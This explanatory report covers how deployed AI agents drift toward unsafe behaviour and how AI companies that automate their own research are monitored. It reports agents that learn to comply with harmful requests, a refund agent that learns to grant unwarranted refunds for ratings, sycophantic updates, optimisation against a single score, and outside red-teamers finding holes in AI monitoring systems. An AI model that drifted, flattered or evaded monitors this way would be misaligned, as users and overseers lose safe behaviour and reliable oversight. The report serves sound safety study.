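An agent can also become less safe when nobody has changed its code. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent solve ordinary programming problems and save the strategies it learned. They then asked it to write harmful programs, with and without access to those strategies. Access lowered its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code from 0.6% to 20.6%.

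In another experiment, a simulated customer service agent remembered its past conversations and the ratings customers gave it. It behaved safely for 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds please customers. By round 60 its safety score had fallen sharply. The test was small, with ten questions every ten rounds. But if the payment company's refund agent learned this way, a test one week could be a poor guide to its behaviour the next.

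Retraining reduced safety more gradually. Shao and colleagues followed models that invent their own coding exercises and train on them, and found that safety declined over 200 training steps even though the exercises contained nothing harmful.

Changes to an agent's workflow also had a large effect. One system learned to make three attempts at each task and combine them, and its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. This happened partly because the combining step favoured the most detailed answer, which tended to be the most dangerous one when the request was harmful.

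The researchers also gave agents pairs of tasks in which a tool written for the first could be unsafe in the second. The agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. That figure measures how carelessly the agents wrote and reused tools, not whether they had become less safe.

Notes about harmless work might simply distract a model by making its instructions longer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested this by replacing the notes with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows how many of 100 harmful browser tasks each model carried out:

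| Model | Without notes | With notes from harmless tasks | With extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

A difference of five tasks for one model could be due to chance. But in a related experiment with fixed notes, all seven models Zhao and colleagues tested became less safe on all three sets of tasks. The notes described how to get things done, and seem to have made the agents more willing to act when they should have refused. More notes made the problem worse. Notes about past refusals reduced it but also led the agents to refuse some harmless requests.

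These models are a year or more old, and newer ones may resist the effect better. The fixes Shao and colleagues tried helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as references and decide for itself cut its harmful output from 20.6% to 13.1%, still far above the original 0.6%.

Reading the agent's notes is easy but may not be enough here, since each note can be harmless on its own. The head of engineering would do better to test the agent with its current memory loaded and repeat the test as the memory grows.

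### Traits that pass between models

Developers often train one model on text that another has written. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* that this can pass on a trait even when the text is unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the method. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and have it continue lists of numbers. They then train a "student" model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes expresses the same preference. In the original experiments, a small OpenAI model named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before such training and more than 60% afterwards.

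The first results suggested that teacher and student had to start from the same base model for a trait to pass between them. Later work on chat models mostly supports this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to pass a love of cats, dogs or tigers between two unrelated models, OLMo and Qwen, and found no transfer in either direction.

A student model can pick up skills as well as preferences from a teacher model's answers. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters answered unrelated questions. A student with the same base model trained on those answers and improved by 16.8 percentage points at counting letters. A student with a different base model scored 9.5% after the same training, about the same as before.

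However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that traits can pass between base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, even when the models differ in starting weights, training data, size and design. It also found that the effect does not depend on LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, although *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* had attributed the effect to it. Using an unrelated teacher therefore seems to lower the risk for the chat models that companies use, but does not eliminate it.

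A reviewer who reads the training data will not find a trait hidden in lists of numbers, but other methods may work. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a finding that most of the effect comes from a few places in the text where teachers with different traits would have chosen different words. If the student ignores those places in training, it mostly fails to pick up the trait. The paper also identifies inherited traits from the change in the student's weights, without the training data. This check requires the weights from before and after training, so a maker could run it before releasing a successor, but a customer who rents the model could not.

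### When the maker's own tests look good

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the results of its standard tests had looked good, and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and launched the update anyway. The changes included training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

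Before Claude Code declined in 2026, Anthropic had already seen Claude's answers get worse while the model's weights stayed the same. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which the company published in September 2025, describes faults in the systems that run its Claude models. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how the company distributed requests among its servers. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users' complaints were confusing because the faults overlapped and affected people differently.

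Customers can be wrong about updates too. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported in July 2023 that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen in three months from 97.6% to 2.4%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The old version had nearly always answered "prime" and the new one nearly always answered "not prime", so neither could do the task. The study also counted code as broken if the model had put formatting marks around it.

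Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the study showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. Such a change can still break software that relies on the model. The payment company's software, for example, will fail if it expects bare code and starts to receive code with formatting marks.

### Detecting a change from outside

A customer can ask a rented model the same questions in March and in June and compare the answers. Because models generate words partly at random, the answers will differ somewhat even if nothing has changed, so the customer has to test whether they differ by more than chance would explain. Such a test can raise a false alarm or miss a real change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) aims to keep the sum of these two error rates low while using few tokens. It covers changes such as retraining, compression of the weights and new hidden instructions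 from the provider.

In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed a test for whether a provider is running the model it advertises, using models whose weights Meta had published. With about ten answers to each question, the test typically caught an altered model 77% of the time. When they tried it on 31 commercial services, 11 gave answers that did not match those from Meta's weights.

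A provider might also replace the model for only some requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers a dishonest provider that sends suspicious-looking questions to the real model and others to a substitute. Test questions therefore need to look like ordinary traffic.

Honest providers of the same model can also differ, because they use different equipment and settings. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that allows for this. The test stayed within its limit on false alarms for all 26 ordinary honest services tried. It also detected when a provider had replaced the model for 10% of requests, using a few hundred requests that cost only cents.

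The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how often a company runs the test. At 5% per test, a company that tests every week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. At 0.1%, the chance is about 5%, but the company needs more questions to catch the same change.

Tests for substitution compare the service with a trusted copy of the model. When the model's weights are secret, customers usually have only their own records of earlier answers to compare against. Those records would not reveal a change made before they began. Even if a test detected a later change, the head of engineering would still have to find out whether the new version handles refunds worse.

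### Fixed versions, repeated tests and going back

The simplest safeguard is to use one dated version of the system for the whole job. This would have protected a company from the GPT-4o update if its provider had offered an older version, but not from the faults Anthropic described, which arose in the servers. Developers also retire old versions, sometimes while long projects still depend on them.

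When a version changes, the company can repeat its tests, but small declines are hard to detect. Suppose an agent used to complete 95% of test jobs correctly and now completes 90%, which doubles its failures. The company would need to test it on about 435 separate jobs before the change and 435 after to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Rare faults can go undetected even if the company releases the new version to a few customers first. If those customers make 5,000 payments, a fault that affects one payment in 10,000 has only a 39% chance of appearing.

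If something goes wrong, the company can return to an earlier version, provided that version still works. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with programs that check permissions before acting. AI editors made the programs more efficient, for example by having them remember that a user had permission instead of checking each time. The edited programs passed every test. But when the researchers changed the rules so that someone else could withdraw a user's permission, some of the programs kept treating withdrawn permission as valid.

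In 22 of 48 runs, the system kept using an unsafe program because it had earned a high score under the old rules, although the archive contained a correct program every time. When the researchers rescored the archive under the new rules, all 48 runs ended with a program that passed the updated tests, but three of those programs were still unsafe on a separate set of tests.

Rejecting bad updates was not enough to keep systems safe either. In 14 cases, the current program was unsafe and both proposed replacements failed the tests. Keeping the current program until something better arrived left the system unsafe in all 14 cases, whereas going back to the original program made it safe in all of them. After a change in the rules, however, the last version that passed may no longer be safe. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* therefore recommends testing an old version under current conditions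 before returning to it, and pausing the system if no version passes. In its main experiment, programs managed this way were fully correct at the end and still cost over 43% less to run, excluding the cost of testing.

Returning an agent to an earlier version does not undo what it has already done, such as paying refunds. It can also leave some of what the agent learned in place. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* cites a finding that deleting the records an agent learned from can leave behind harmful skills it built from them.

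### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators face the same problem with software that improves after it goes on sale. In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

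The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025. A plan describes the changes, sets out a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that looks for broken bones in X-rays. Its plan might be to retrain the software on images from two new types of scanner, test each new version on 1,000 previously unused images, and release the version only if it misses no more fractures than the current one. The company could not use the plan to start looking for tumours, because the changes must stay within the device's intended use.

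The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the law's requirements, before they go on sale and again after any "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee it and it either affects the system's compliance with the law or changes its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the first assessment do not count as substantial.

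Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. An ordinary payment program would probably not count as high-risk, but a company could use the method in its own contracts.

Both laws work best when the maker knows what will change and can say how to test it. A maker whose product uses a rented model may not know what the next update will contain. Even a planned change can have an effect that the plan's tests do not measure, as OpenAI's tests did not measure flattery. Under the European rule, an unforeseen change may require a new assessment, but someone has to notice it first.

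A plan for the payment company's refund agent could say that the agent may learn from customers' ratings. It probably wouldn't list the lesson that unreasonable refunds earn good ratings, because nobody intends the agent to learn that. The plan could instead set a limit on refunds, such as 3% of payments, and call for switching off learning and restoring last week's memory whenever refunds exceed it. This would catch some unforeseen changes, but only those that affect a figure someone had thought to watch. If the agent began to refuse valid refunds while granting an equal number of bad ones, the total would stay the same.

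## AI companies that delegate AI research to their own models

When an AI company uses its models to build their successors, each job it delegates helps produce the model that will do the next one. The jobs are large, and nobody can reliably work out a model's reasons from its weights. A wrong rounding rule in the payment program affects only the customers of the company that uses it, but a comparable mistake in AI research could change how the next model behaves on every job, including checking its own successor.

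### What Anthropic hands to Claude

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude's share of the code Anthropic merges rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. When it polled 130 research staff in March, the median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

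In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it.

Claude does best when someone else sets the goal and a program can measure the result. For example, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness tests. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had made the original code about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

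A model's ability to choose the next step in research is harder to measure. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a detour, and asked models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But on 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The model is therefore most helpful to researchers who can tell when their own plans are about to go wrong.

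In September, Anthropic published figures on the share of its AI research and development done by AI. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures, explains that they use a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. One step below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from general instructions while people only supervise. Claude led about 26% of the work in this way in August, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

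To get these figures, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. The rise since February is too large to be explained by modest rating errors. Smaller changes in future will be harder to interpret, especially if Anthropic replaces the rating model.

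### Agents that do alignment research

Anthropic has also delegated alignment research to AI agents. In an experiment it published in April 2026, agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The weaker model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

The experiment had a numerical score. The floor was how well the weak model did by itself, and the ceiling was how well the strong model did when it had trained on correct answers. The researchers measured how much of the gap a method closed:

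share of gap closed = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose the weak model answers 60% of questions correctly and the ceiling is 80%. A strong model that learns from the weak one and reaches 70% has closed half the gap.

The agents closed 97% of the gap, compared with about 23% for two human researchers who worked for roughly a week. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with one another. Together they worked 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. Two people working 40-hour weeks would have spent about a tenth as many hours, so the comparison does not show which group was more productive per hour. But a company can buy another 800 agent hours far more easily than it can hire researchers.

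The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Agents that try many ideas against one score may find a method that improves that score but little else. Methods can also fail on larger models for ordinary technical reasons, so poor transfer does not prove that anyone gamed the measure. Researchers could learn more by withholding several problems until the agents had finished, then testing the winning method on them.

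People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents were doing the kind of measurable research that Carlsmith wants to automate first. The score also depended on knowing the correct answers, so people couldn't calculate it for questions they can't answer.

### What people still review

Anthropic says that reviewing code has become a bottleneck now that Claude writes so much of it. An automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change before it can merge. When the company ran this reviewer on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. That is useful, because those bugs had got past skilled engineers, but the reviewer would still have missed the rest.

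The engineers direct and review the work, but they can come to understand it less well. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

Other programs monitor the agents. In August 2026, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions, and a monitor blocked about one action in every 47,000. A second monitor checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. It passes the 50 or so with the highest priority to people, as IT之家 reports. If 200 of a week's flagged transcripts contained a serious problem, people would see only about a quarter of them even if the monitor ranked every transcript perfectly.

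Outsiders have found weaknesses in such monitoring. METR's list of its 2026 publications describes how a staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later did the same with OpenAI's monitoring, with similar results. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

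### A safety argument based on a survey

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are safe enough to use. In the February 2026 report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed this argument and concluded in May that the report did not adequately support it.

Anthropic's evidence included a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such survey questions accurately.

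METR's other main objection was that Anthropic's reasoning had concentrated on whether AI could take over research completely, when AI could speed up the development of dangerous systems long before that. A company that becomes concerned only at full automation could miss most of the acceleration.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. By the time of the review, METR had run its own tests of the model, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any important field. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed.

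The February report also relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published, such as internal tests of research ability. METR saw some of this evidence through other projects. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* does not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

A review can find real faults but come too late to affect the model that matters most. Anthropic's research staff were already using Mythos Preview in March, two months before METR published its assessment of the argument about Opus 4.6.

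### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

For its next, much more extensive investigation, METR had staff work at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed around 15 employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also offered measurements from the training of its models and forecasts for a future one.

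METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers only tasks with clear goals and answers that people can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

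The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast the number rose before and after October 2025. It could include unreleased models, because Anthropic told it when each one became available to most employees. The answer varied with the method:

| Basis for the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
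|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other companies' models | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval reflects uncertainty about each model's score, but not about which models belong in the analysis. METR suggested two reasons why the figure falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic's older models may have scored below their true ability, which would make later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic's models also now get nearly everything right on some of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

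METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have moved at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up to credit to AI, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

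The acceleration so far comes mainly from people working with AI. METR found that AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers had seen early signs that it might soon.

Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers cannot judge how thoroughly METR looked for them or which ones it ruled out.

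### From faster researchers to faster progress

Staff at Anthropic think AI speeds up their own work far more than it speeds up the company's progress. In informal Slack polls in October, where people voted with emoji, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A 12-fold speed-up for researchers and a doubling of the company's progress could both be correct, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run.

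*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates roughly how much faster researchers would have to improve methods for AI progress to double in speed. Ajeya Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. In her model, AI progress comes from better methods and more computing power. Suppose each had been adding one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To reach four units a year while computing power still adds one, better methods have to add three, so researchers have to improve them three times as fast as before.

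They also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important, which gives

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much labour. Because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain, Cotra estimates that four to nine times as much labour is needed. The easiest discoveries come first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labour. She therefore guesses that AI now makes researchers about ten times as fast.

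Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a speed-up about ten times larger than the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate and relates speed-ups to overall progress very differently.

| Source of the estimate | How much faster researchers must work to double overall progress |
|---|---|
| Redwood Research | About 5 times |
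| Cotra | About 10 times, after months of faster progress |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate | About 40 times |

The same survey can support opposite conclusions, depending on which estimate is used. If staff really work 12 times as fast, progress should have more than doubled on Redwood Research's figure, but should be well short of doubling on Anthropic's. METR's benchmark analysis measures progress directly, so it doesn't need to convert staff speed into progress. But it can only measure a model that already exists, whereas a survey could give an earlier warning.

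### A threshold of two

The exact figure matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks, includes a warning threshold for the pace of AI progress. As Cotra describes it, the threshold is met when capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration plausibly comes from AI and not from more computing power or other resources.

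In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa, METR saw a more cautious private version. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also said that an overall speedup of more than two times was plausible. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

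In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true because a warning threshold should be crossed before the danger is high.

In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks it already has. She could be wrong even if METR's estimate is right, because METR compared recent progress with a period that may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate, so progress could be twice as fast as in METR's period and still not meet the threshold.

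An uncertain measurement is a poor trigger for an important decision. When the plausible range is 1.3 to 3, honest people can disagree about whether the company has reached 2. The company making the decision also has commercial reasons to prefer a figure just below 2.

### Evidence the public cannot see

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that evidence had been redacted, and list the kinds of evidence it could not describe, which included estimates of how quickly Anthropic was improving its algorithms, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts.

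Anthropic's reason is plausible. If METR had described a measurement that showed which training method was working best, competitors could have copied the method. Publishing such details to warn people about fast progress could speed it up further. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

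But a company could give the same reason for removing evidence that would embarrass it, and readers couldn't tell the difference. METR's list helps because it shows which conclusions depend on hidden evidence. Readers still have to trust METR's interpretation of that evidence, and METR says much of it could plausibly be read in several ways.

There are fair reasons to trust METR. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic. It did accept free tokens (the units in which companies measure and sell model use) and used most of them to analyse data. In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which should reduce any need for fees from the companies it assesses. It also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one team member, who declined, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

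However, METR depends on Anthropic for access, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect whether companies let it in again. Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR had not reached a conclusion about this division. Anthropic's September figures did cover computing power, but outsiders have to trust the company that they are accurate.

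The public therefore relies on METR, METR relies on records that Anthropic chose to share, and Anthropic relies on Claude for much of the work and for many of the measurements. Claude reviews the code, rates how much of the research is automated and judges whether coding sessions succeeded. METR's analysis probably used Anthropic's models too, given where the tokens came from. This doesn't show that Claude has distorted anything, but if it tended to rate its own work too generously, the same error could affect several measurements at once, and they would appear to confirm one another.

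Like Wentworth's client, who could not judge an expert, an AI company may not be able to judge all the research it delegates to its own models. The public also cannot judge the company's evidence about those models. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood. It adds that people might fail to build the tools needed to detect this.

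### Proposals for outside checks

The public currently learns about automated AI research mostly through what companies choose to disclose. *When AI Builds AI*, by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" and argues for carefully designed transparency measures. It also warns that existing benchmarks cannot show how fast AI research is being automated or where this will lead.

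Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed people from several independent organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as the share of research that AI leads. Because several organisations would take part, the assessment would not depend on one team's judgement, and the company would find it harder to punish one evaluator for criticism without the others noticing. But the plan is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

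Another proposal is for companies and outside groups to collect the same measurements over time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests tracking how researchers spend their hours, how much companies spend on computing and other capital compared with staff, and how often AI systems subvert their instructions or controls. For example, a company could report, without revealing its training methods, that its researchers' time for checking results had fallen from ten hours a week to two while the number of experiments had tripled. Each experiment would then be getting about a fifteenth as much human attention.

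Legislators could also demand evidence directly. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should want to see the full METR report. A subpoena does not depend on the company's goodwill, but legislators would need experts to interpret what they received.

The need to protect company secrets is the most serious objection to all of these. Every organisation that holds a company's secrets is another target for thieves. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they did not reach anything sensitive. Evaluators could reduce the risk by examining records inside the company and taking away only their conclusions, but that would leave readers in much the same position as the redactions did. Keeping everything secret has dangers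 too. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that in December 2025 OpenAI described self-improving AI as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it.

Cost is a weaker objection. METR's assessment took about 28 person-weeks, plus the time of the Anthropic staff who helped. Permanent teams would cost more. If three organisations each placed three people at each of four companies, they would need 36 evaluators who understood the research well enough to notice what was missing. Such people are scarce, and AI companies want to hire them too, as the job offer to METR's team member shows.

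The speed of AI development may be harder to deal with. METR published its view of the July 15 models on November 5, sixteen weeks later. If Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, it made as much progress in those sixteen weeks as it previously would have in more than seven months. Embedded evaluators could report sooner, but a thorough review takes time, and a company that paused for each one might fall behind competitors that did not.

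Anthropic says it would probably slow down or pause temporarily if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Verifying that would be difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. Evaluators inside each company could help, but they would have to know about every large computing site the company used.

A more modest rule would have a company tell its evaluators about a new model on the day it became available to most of the company's staff, whether or not the company planned to release it. METR used this date to place unreleased models on its timeline. Evaluators told that day could start testing earlier, before the model had done much of the work on its successor.
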